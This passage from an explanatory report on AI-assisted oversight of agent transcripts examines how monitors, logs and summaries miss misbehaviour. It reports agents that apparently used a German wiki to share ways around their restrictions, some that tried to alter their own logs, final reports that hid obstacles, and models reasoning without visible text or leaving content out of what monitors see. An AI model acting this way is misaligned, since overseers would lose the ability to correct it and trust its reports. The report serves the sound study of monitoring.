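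All eight people narrowed their search early. One started with 725 reports about the European Space Agency, cut them to 419 by date, opened 28 and relied mainly on three. Each of the others ended with 22 to 194 reports, opened 4 to 29 and relied on no more than four. All eight opened reports from only one list of results. Some said they didn't know what else the database held or that they ought to search again, but none of them searched again. All eight missed some of the nine best reports without realising it.

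Four of the eight analysts relied on at least one of the best reports. They opened 22 reports on average and worked for 78 minutes, compared with 7 reports and 32 minutes for the other four. None of the first four said anything inaccurate in their briefings, but three of the others did. Patterson and colleagues think persistence made the difference, and they found little support for nine other explanations, but eight people are too few to be sure. Even the first four analysts each left out 5 to 13 of the 20 topics on the researchers' list.

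The rocket was carrying four satellites for a programme to study the solar wind, and one analyst concluded that the accident had ended the programme. A scientist had said so in a report published the day after the explosion. According to later reports in the database, the programme would rebuild all four satellites, but the analyst opened only seven reports, and those weren't among them. He stopped because he judged from the remaining titles that he wouldn't find anything new.

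One analyst opened five of the nine best reports, more than any other analyst, and opened only 14 reports in all. His final search was for "software" and "guidance", which were central to the failure. He found good evidence quickly because his search already contained much of the answer.

An assistant could now read all 2,000 reports, so nobody would have to choose which ones to open by their titles. It would probably have found the news about the satellites if someone had asked for the accident's latest known effects. But people then have to narrow down what the assistants write, and the Hugging Face investigators ran out of time to take in everything the assistants wrote.

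In a 2002 paper on data overload, Woods, Patterson and Roth argued that the hardest part is finding what matters when nobody can say in advance which data will be informative. Patterson and colleagues had already concluded that a good tool should draw people's attention to important data they don't know to look for, and should discourage them from stopping too early. They noted that this is harder than summarising each message or helping people find what they have decided they need.

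More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes an experiment in which experts on horse racing predicted the results of past races from 5 facts about the horses, then from 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose. They had chosen the most useful facts first, so the later ones may have added little. An overseer who gets a new kind of evidence might learn more than the experts did, but feeling better informed is not a reliable sign of having learned more.

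### The posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues announced in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. About 17,000 of these were on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

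The agents apparently had to look up facts on the web within a time limit. They were meant to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, explains that two of the researchers found the posts by searching the public internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents, without a tip or any access to OpenAI's systems. Their question was broad enough that they found something they couldn't have described beforehand.

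A moderator had already seen some of the posts without asking this question. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows that the moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam, which was a sensible explanation for lists of links on a quiet wiki. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.

Stan's headline goes too far if it means that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the agents' posts on the wiki. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. Von Arx and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenAI had discovered the posts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

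The reports on the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August don't explicitly mention the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI excluded it from the outside investigation. Whatever their purpose, the agreed terms did have that effect, because they started the period under study on 26 June, after the agents had written almost all of their posts, and left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Better assistants would not have helped Wijk and colleagues investigate something their terms excluded. The main obstacle here was that people who knew something had not told the public.

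What happened next is better evidence that people may have the records but not know what to ask. Once the first discovery was public, anyone who ran a wiki knew what to look for in their own logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked whether agents had used its sites in similar ways. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it believes were OpenAI's, as well as failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. It also found heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation announced this in October, about five months after the outage.

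### Exploring without a question

An assistant can help even when people don't know what to ask. It can sort all the transcripts into groups, show people random passages, and list what it hasn't examined. It can also give warnings that nobody asked for, though these help only if people take them seriously. Most of these methods still require somebody to decide what to look for.

To cluster transcripts, someone has to choose what makes two of them similar. Suppose OpenAI had clustered the transcripts of its web-search agents in late June. Grouping them by topic would have put an agent that looked up construction wages with others that looked up wages, whether or not it had posted on DSEwiki. If OpenAI had grouped them by the outside websites that agents had written to, DSEwiki would have stood out at once, but someone would first have had to think that writing to outside websites mattered.

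An assistant could try fifty ways of grouping the transcripts, which would make it more likely to find a useful one but would give people far more to read. The wiki would also have been much easier to find in late June, when the agents' posts had become more numerous, than in early June. Transluce advises users of its Docent Agent to say exactly what they mean by a failure. That works well for people looking for a known kind of problem, but an overseer who suspects nothing can't follow the advice.

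A better starting point is a list of what the agents are supposed to do. The web-search agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, so even someone with no suspicions would know to ask whether any of them had written to it. A company could run one sweep for each such rule. This method can find broken rules, including ones that nobody expected agents to break, but it can't find harm that no rule forbids. In the shared file of tips example, agents were allowed to read and add to the file, so a check for unauthorised messages would not have caught the bad tip.

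People can also ask an assistant to look for anything else that seems wrong. This is how Anthropic's monitoring caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. But the Hugging Face investigators found that such open requests produce many false leads along with the real ones. They are therefore worth making only if someone has time to check the answers.

Random reading lets people recognise problems they would never have thought to ask about. It is a good way to find common habits, but it is very unlikely to turn up a single disaster. Suppose an overseer spends about 27 hours reading 200 random passages of 2,000 words each from the 1,300 transcripts. If something odd is visible in 1% of all passages, the overseer has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it is visible in only ten of the million or so passages, the chance is about 0.2%.

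The overseer also has to recognise what they are seeing. The wiki's moderator mistook the agents' posts for spam. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote abbreviated messages, which would have been even harder to judge from a single passage. An assistant can explain a confusing passage, but if its explanation is wrong, it could make something alarming look ordinary.

If an overseer picks passages to read with a random number generator, a dishonest assistant can't steer the overseer away from the evidence unless it can alter the records. If the assistant clusters the transcripts instead, it could easily hide evidence by leaving a few out or giving a group a dull title. This alone makes random reading worth some of an overseer's time, even though an honest assistant would usually find more in the same number of hours.

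A list of what the assistant hadn't examined would have helped the overseer who believed that agents were overlooking a missing package. The assistant had read only the agents' final messages, and knowing this would have given the overseer a reason to ask for the rest of the transcripts. Docent's analysis plans already provide much of what such a list would contain. The analysts who studied the rocket accident had no comparable way to see how the reports they had found related to the rest of the database.

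Such a list has to be selective, because an assistant could describe endless things it hasn't done. It should include the runs a filter removed, the parts of the transcripts no model read, and the groups nobody has opened. It can include missing records only if the assistant knows or suspects they exist. The posts on DSEwiki were on a stranger's server, so a list of unread transcripts would not have included them.

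Letting more people ask questions may help as much as any of these methods. Website owners will ask what agents did to their sites, and customers will ask about their own bills. Von Arx and colleagues published the agents' posts with personal information removed, along with a tool for exploring them, and invited others to write their own analyses. A company that can't publish its transcripts could give them to a second team and reward it for finding what the first team missed, which is part of what the opposing side does in a lawsuit.

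## What logs leave out

Even when an overseer asks the right question, an assistant can answer only from what the system recorded and what can be inferred from those records. Software engineers faced this limit long before AI agents existed. A large website, like a system of agents, consists of many programs that send one another work, and nobody can watch them all.

### Following one request

Engineers use logs, traces and metrics to work out what such a system is doing, an ability they call observability. Metrics are numbers measured at regular intervals, such as requests per second or free memory. They take little space to store and quickly show that something is wrong, but one number covers thousands of requests and seldom shows which of them failed. Engineers use traces to find that out.

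*Dapper* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which gives each incoming request an identification number. Every program includes this number with any work it hands to another program. The system records each piece of work as a "span" with a start time, an end time and the number of the span that caused it, so software can later arrange the spans into a tree. If a page took two seconds to load, the tree might show that the payment service took 1.7 seconds and spent most of that time waiting for a database.

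Tracing every request slowed a test of Google's web search by about 16%, so the first production version of Dapper traced roughly one request in 1,024. That is enough to find a common fault, because the fault recurs thousands of times in a busy service. But if a fault affects only five requests, the chance that Dapper traced any of them is about 0.5%. Some newer tools wait until a request has finished and keep every trace that ended in an error. These tools would not help with the shop's third agent, because its run ended with a report that all tests passed.

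Agent systems have less reason to sample. The text of all 1,300 transcripts in the earlier example would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Missing links are a bigger problem for these systems. A trace breaks wherever a program fails to pass on the identification number, so Google's engineers had to fix dozens of applications by hand. Traces also miss influences that don't travel along a request. As the Dapper paper notes, a request can be slow because others were ahead of it in a queue, and its trace shows the wait but not the cause. The bakery agent's bad tip spread through a shared file, so a trace of another team's work would show an agent reading the file but no link to the agent that wrote the tip.

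### What outages taught engineers

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain several faults and usually run in a partly broken state. They keep working because they have backups and people constantly adjust to problems. A disaster requires several faults to combine, so Cook considered it a mistake to name one of them as the root cause. He also warned that people who know how an accident ended overestimate how obvious the warning signs were at the time.

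An assistant asked why the third agent made a false report could answer that a package was missing, that agents could report only "pass" or "fail", or that the lead agent checked nothing. Each answer is true, and fixing any one of these faults might have prevented the harm. The overseer can't tell from the records of bad runs alone which fault mattered most, because the same faults may have been present in many runs that ended well. The overseer would learn more by also asking about the 39 agents that lacked the package but did not make a false report.

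The *STELLA* report (2017) came out of a workshop where engineers from several companies reviewed outages they had handled. It points out that engineers never see the running system itself. They type commands, read screens, and infer the rest. Each engineer's own picture of the system is therefore incomplete and partly out of date, and an outage often reveals the errors in it. The engineers diagnosed problems partly by pooling what each of them knew, such as what somebody had changed the week before and why. An assistant that reads only logs doesn't have this knowledge. It could find that lead agents accept two statuses, but perhaps only whoever designed the form knows why.

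### A chip with every transistor recorded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested a version of the idea that recording more is enough to understand a system. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, they could record the state of every transistor at every moment and repeat any experiment exactly. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings.

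One method was to disable transistors one at a time, much as researchers study patients with brain injuries. Nearly half made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. A smaller number stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and one game happened to depend on them, so a researcher who called them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. Other methods found real patterns in the activity, but none showed how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could tell because engineers already know how the chip works.

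The result is a warning about methods as much as about data, and better experiments might have revealed more. It also applies only partly to agents, because transcripts consist largely of words, which are far easier to interpret than transistor states. But an assistant that finds which transcripts contain a false report, and what else they have in common, could easily make the Donkey Kong mistake.

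### How well AI finds causes in these data

*OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether language models can diagnose failures in ordinary software. It contains 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. Depending on the question, the model has to identify when the failure began, which component failed, why it failed, or some combination. An answer counts only if every requested part is right. The best system in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent with tools made for the task, solved 11.3% of the cases. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Several stronger models have come out since, so neither score is a good guide to what an assistant can do now.

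The log of a single run doesn't show whether a failure was typical or unlucky, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time with identical instructions. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) makes this point, and describes automated diagnosis of agent systems as still so limited that developers have to find and interpret failures themselves. Five developers who worked with the researchers wanted to line up repeated runs by milestone, such as the point at which an agent had learned a database's structure, and see where the runs diverged. They also wanted summaries, but consistently asked for access to the original logs as well.

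An overseer therefore needs new runs to answer some questions about causes. If the overseer repeats the shop's repair ten times and gets seven false reports, the fault is probably in how the work is set up. If none of the reports are false, the original false report may have been a rare slip.

### Who allowed it, and why

Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to logging and found that most recorded an operation's inputs and outputs, but fewer recorded the agent's reasoning or permissions. A logging system can observe a command directly, but it can record the agent's reasoning only if the agent exposes it, and a permission only if something links that permission to the action.

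Suppose the shop's second agent changes the refund settings while it writes the fix. The log shows the change, the time and the result. It may not show whether the lead agent ordered the change, or whether the company had given the lead agent the authority to do so. In that case, an assistant could list every change to the refund settings but could not tell which were unauthorised. It might guess from the job descriptions, and the overseer should know that the answer is a guess.

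Some designs already fill this gap. One approach in the survey puts a shared gateway between agents and outside tools that records who delegated each action and with what authority. Another stores an agent's intent, observations, evidence and changes of plan as separate parts of each step. These designs would make an assistant's job much easier, though an agent still has to describe its intent accurately.

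### When the reasoning is missing from the page

Visible reasoning is the most useful record of why an agent acted. In the Hugging Face attack, it was the main evidence that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. But a model performs a long calculation to produce each word, and none of that calculation appears in the text. It needs to write out steps only when a problem is too long to work through internally, much as people can add small numbers in their heads but need paper for long division. The written reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the answer.

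Chen, Benton and colleagues showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave models questions that included a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A model that omits the hint is not necessarily lying, because it may have no accurate account of what influenced it. An assistant that sincerely reports such reasoning will repeat the omission.

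Researchers saw early that this record might get worse. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models were poor at controlling what their reasoning contained, which makes it harder for them to hide something on purpose.

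By the end of the year, tests of unreleased models had led AISI to conclude that several of the properties oversight depends on were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute had predicted this in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Some of the properties have weakened faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

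The clearest change is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could manage. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

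An agent that does more reasoning without writing it down leaves an overseer a less complete record, even if it has nothing to hide. Deciding to skip some tests takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so the third agent might make that decision without writing about it. An agent deliberately omits something only if it wants to conceal it or someone has told it to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both changes to ordinary ways of improving models. Working without written steps gets easier as a model's perplexity falls, and with some changes to its architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 4, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text produced by other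 models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measurements imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as they get more intelligent. draganover's blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence on perplexity and calls for every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the work they can do without written steps.

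The record still has value. OpenAI reported that some GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter their own logs, and 凤凰网 notes that their reasoning revealed it. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. For now, an assistant that finds an incriminating passage has good evidence of misbehaviour, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the agents behaved well.

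### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

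I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

If an agent is equally likely to report "pass" or "fail", a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the agent's reasoning lets the reader predict the report with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. The method helped in all three cases, and it also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models with undamaged reasoning.

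This is encouraging, but predicting an output is different from explaining it. If an agent writes "I will report that all tests pass", a reader can predict its report without learning that the agent skipped some of the tests.

### Translating a model's internal activity

Agent logs normally leave out another source of evidence, the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes to produce each word. One reason is the amount of data. A model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 numbers per layer for each token would produce about 4 terabytes over a transcript of 2 million tokens, at two bytes per number. Storing this for 1,300 transcripts would take more than 5,000 terabytes. A company that keeps the model and the exact text can recompute the activity for the passages that matter, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not, because OpenAI had shut down the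 research model.

Researchers with access to this activity can record all of it and still not understand it, much like Jonas and Kording with their chip. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving practical. His reasons include that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

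One of the team's simpler tools, the Jacobian lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each input would change each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed conversion from the model's activity to words, but some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that groups similar activity, computes a separate table for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

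A readout from the third agent with words such as "missing" and "skip" just before the false report would suggest that the agent knew about the package, but it would not show that this knowledge led to the report. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the concept inside the model and see whether the report changed. Some tools produce whole sentences, which are easier to read, but a fluent sentence can be wrong, and the reader has no original in a human language to check it against.

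Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as the basis for some of its production monitors. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agents from a developer usually doesn't have. Its overseer would have to ask the developer what the agent was thinking, and couldn't repeat the measurement.

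## How AI summaries change what a reader concludes

An overseer with complete records will still usually decide based on a summary. The summary can lead to the wrong decision even if every sentence in it is true. Whoever writes it, including an honest assistant, has to choose which facts to include, which to put first, what words to use and how confidently to state the conclusions.

### One run, two true summaries

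Suppose the online shop has an agent copy its 20,000 customer records to a new database overnight. The agent can't open one folder, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in a settings file. It copies 19,940 records and finishes two hours early. The other 60 fail to copy, and all belong to customers waiting for refunds. The agent compares 200 copies with the originals and finds no errors. In the morning, the overseer has to decide whether to let it do the same job for another shop.

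One assistant summarizes an agent's job: "The agent copied 19,940 of 20,000 records and finished two hours early. It resolved an access problem. The copies match the originals." Another summarizes the same job: "The agent used an administrator's password that nobody had given it. It failed to copy the records of 60 customers who are waiting for refunds. It gets around access limits." An overseer would probably approve the next job after reading the first summary and stop it after reading the second.

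| | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Omits the refunds | Omits the 19,940 successes |
| Emphasis | Opens with the number copied | Opens with the password |
| Wording | "Resolved an access problem" | "Used an administrator's password that nobody had given it" |
| Confidence | "The copies match", based on 200 of them | "Gets around access limits", based on one occasion |

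Drill-down would fix the wording, because an overseer who opened the passage about the access problem would read about the password. But it would reveal the refunds only if the overseer wondered about the missing 60 records. The confident claim that all the copies are correct may be true, but the assistant couldn't know that. If 100 of them were wrong, a random check of 200 would miss every one more than a third of the time.

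In psychology, a framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by presenting the same facts differently, as *Framing Matters* (2026) explains. The standard example, which *CogBias* (2026) repeats, comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. People were less willing to gamble when the descriptions counted the 200 who would be saved than when they counted the 400 who would die. The average effect across many such experiments is moderate.

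*CogBias* also cites two 2024 studies that found framing effects in language models about as large as those in people. An assistant may therefore pick up a framing while reading the transcript, which could be one reason the assistants in the Hugging Face investigation adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied.

### Facts that drop out

The first summary of an agent's work is usually the agent's own final report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. According to a summary of the findings relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models knew about the obstacles they left out. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than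 its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so the omissions may be more or less common in real work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". An agent that hides an obstacle to look successful is being deceptive, but an agent might also leave one out because it found a way around it and thought the reader wouldn't care. The extra instructions worked, which suggests that at least some of the omissions were of this more innocent kind.

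Each further layer of summary can lose more information. If each layer keeps a given fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two layers keep it 81% of the time and five keep it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Sometimes the overseer needs two facts together, such as that a package was missing and that the agent reported a pass. If the two facts survive independently of each other, both get through five layers only 35% of the time.

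The assumption of independence is wrong if the models at every layer treat the same kinds of facts as important. Suppose that, out of 100 facts, 80 look important and always survive, while 20 look minor and each layer drops half of those it receives. The first layer still keeps 90 of the 100. After five layers about 81 remain, compared with 59 if the losses were independent, but on average fewer than one of the 20 minor-looking facts is left. A company that measured only the average would see a good result, even though the missing package might well be among the facts that were dropped.

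As with clustering, rare problems are the most likely to be lost, because a problem has one chance to reach the final report for each transcript it appears in. Later rounds of summarizing may also lose more, because one short report has to cover hundreds of summaries.

Something similar happens inside a single long run. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With that model, OpenAI introduced a way for Codex to keep notes instead of repeatedly compressing everything. According to the Chinese version of the announcement, the earlier text also stays searchable, so the agent can look up a test result that its notes omit. Overseers would benefit from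 the same arrangement, though an assistant will search the original text only if it has some sign that something is missing.

### Emphasis, wording and what readers do

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of a text. They had several models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed in 21.86% of cases. To measure emphasis, they divided each original into thirds and compared each third with the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers more models and gives higher figures,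 26.42% for tone and 10.12% for emphasis.

Most of these changes were mild. In the earlier version, the most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, and no more than 4% of any model's summaries switched between positive and negative. A changed label isn't always a distortion. One reviewer praised a tablet's apps and wallpapers at length, complained about its storage, and said near the end that they were returning it. The model's summary kept the complaints and the return but little of the praise, so its label changed from neutral to negative, though a shopper might reasonably prefer it to the full review.

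In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is large, but the researchers had deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The experiment shows that a badly skewed summary can change people's choices, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The models were also mostly small and included GPT-3.5, so the rate at which their summaries changed the original is weak evidence about current models. The effect on readers is more likely to hold for newer models, because a skewed summary can mislead people whichever model wrote it. Overseers might read more carefully than people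 in a hypothetical shopping task, although they also have more to read.

Amazon sales data provide some evidence that AI summaries influence what people buy. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that Amazon's AI summaries are more positive for sellers who manipulate their reviews than for other sellers with the same average rating. Another version of the study, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, reports that after Amazon introduced the summaries, these sellers' sales ranks improved by around 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon itself worsened by around 10%. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes may have contributed. The study attributes the bias to the way the summaries extract keywords, so it could arise without anyone at Amazon intending it.

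Agents have a similar influence over summaries of their own work, because they write much of the text in their transcripts. If an agent describes its progress ten times and mentions a skipped test once, an honest assistant that gives each topic space in proportion to its share of the transcript will produce a flattering summary.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A summary can also state a finding more broadly than the original did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they were based on. They checked whether each summary dropped a limit on whom a result applied to, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. One paper reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled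 blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, but it made most models draw broad conclusions more often. The table gives the share of summaries with broad conclusions for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had such conclusions themselves.

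| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. Making the models' output less random helped more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the most predictable setting than at a typical setting.

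Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening a claim, though many readers wouldn't notice the difference. They didn't measure what readers concluded, and the models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier. Still, most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. An overseer would face the same problem if an assistant reported that "agents skip tests" after finding skipped tests in 37 of the 200 runs it read.

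Current models also differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the firm Artificial Analysis has since revised. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of saying it didn't know. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

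Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If one guesses on half of the rest, a quarter of the answers a reader gets from it are wrong. If the other guesses on only 4% of the rest, about one in 39 of its answers is wrong. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%. Before GPT-6.2 came out, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

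The test measures what models remember, but an analysis assistant can consult the transcripts, so a model that guesses about obscure facts won't necessarily guess about a log it can read. Some questions have no answer in the records, though, such as who authorised a change that nobody logged. A model that tends to guess could easily mislead an overseer on those questions.

### Whether a second summary helps

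People also frame their reports. A manager who wants the copying project to continue would probably write something close to the favourable summary. But people did better in the one direct comparison here. Peters and Chin-Yee found that experts' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. However, the experts were writing for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a press office or a team reporting on its own agents.

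An overseer can also ask the model to write the summary differently, but general instructions have a poor record. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and UC San Diego reports that none worked in all cases. Telling one Llama model to be an unbiased summariser reduced changes of tone in news interviews from 21.9% to 21.0% but increased them in reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. Having it summarise each third of a review separately made the summaries more like the whole text, but the share that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

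OpenAI's instructions about obstacles worked much better. The models were far more capable, but the instructions also had a narrower aim. That is a reason to ask an assistant for specific information, such as what failed, what nobody checked and how many records support each claim, instead of asking it to be fair.

The overseer could go further and ask for opposing briefs, with one assistant making the best case for approving the next job and another making the best case against it. This would have helped with the copied records, because the two summaries together mention the successes, the password and the refunds. But neither mentions that the agent checked only 200 copies, so an overseer who read both would still believe it had checked them all. To correct that, each assistant would have to read the other's brief and challenge its claims. Even then, both might overlook the same weakness.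 Two briefs of equal length can also make a one-sided case look balanced.

A company could test whether the opposing briefs are worth the extra reading. It could give some overseers one summary of a run, others two opposing briefs, and others the full transcript, then ask them all whether to let the agent continue. The best format would be the one that most often led to the same decision as the full transcript. The runs would have to be short enough to read in full, so the test would not measure well how much information is lost over many layers of summaries. To measure that, the company could plant a few important facts in the transcripts and count how many reach the final report.

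## Whether assistants share the blind spots of the agents they explain

An overseer who doubts one assistant's account can ask another to read the same transcripts. The second opinion adds little if the assistants make the same mistakes as each other or as the agents they are reading about. In the shop example, the third agent decided that a missing package did not matter. An assistant built on the same model might read that decision, find it reasonable and leave it out of its report.

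### Why a second AI can miss the same thing

An assistant and the agent it explains can lack the same information. Suppose a test program exits without an error when a package is missing, and neither model has learned this. The agent will report that the test passed, and the assistant will treat that report as correct.

Assistants and agents can also keep the same information when they summarize. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what 13 models kept when shortening a text. The models largely kept the same information, but their choices matched people's only weakly. An assistant may therefore be able to identify a skipped test and still leave it out of a summary, for the same reason the agent left it out of its final report.

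A model may also rate text too highly when it resembles the model's own. The assistant would then notice the agent's decision about the package but judge it too leniently.

An assistant that sincerely tries to help can still share the blind spots of the agents it explains, because developers train their models on much of the same public internet and use similar methods to learn from human feedback. Some also train a model on another model's outputs (distillation). *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and others which found that these practices link the behaviour of models from different makers, and that models used as judges approve too much of the work of models they are more closely linked to. If the assistant and the agent are the same model, they share all of their training and differ only in what they have been asked to do and what they have read.

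### Programs that failed together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the versions vote on each answer. The method is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

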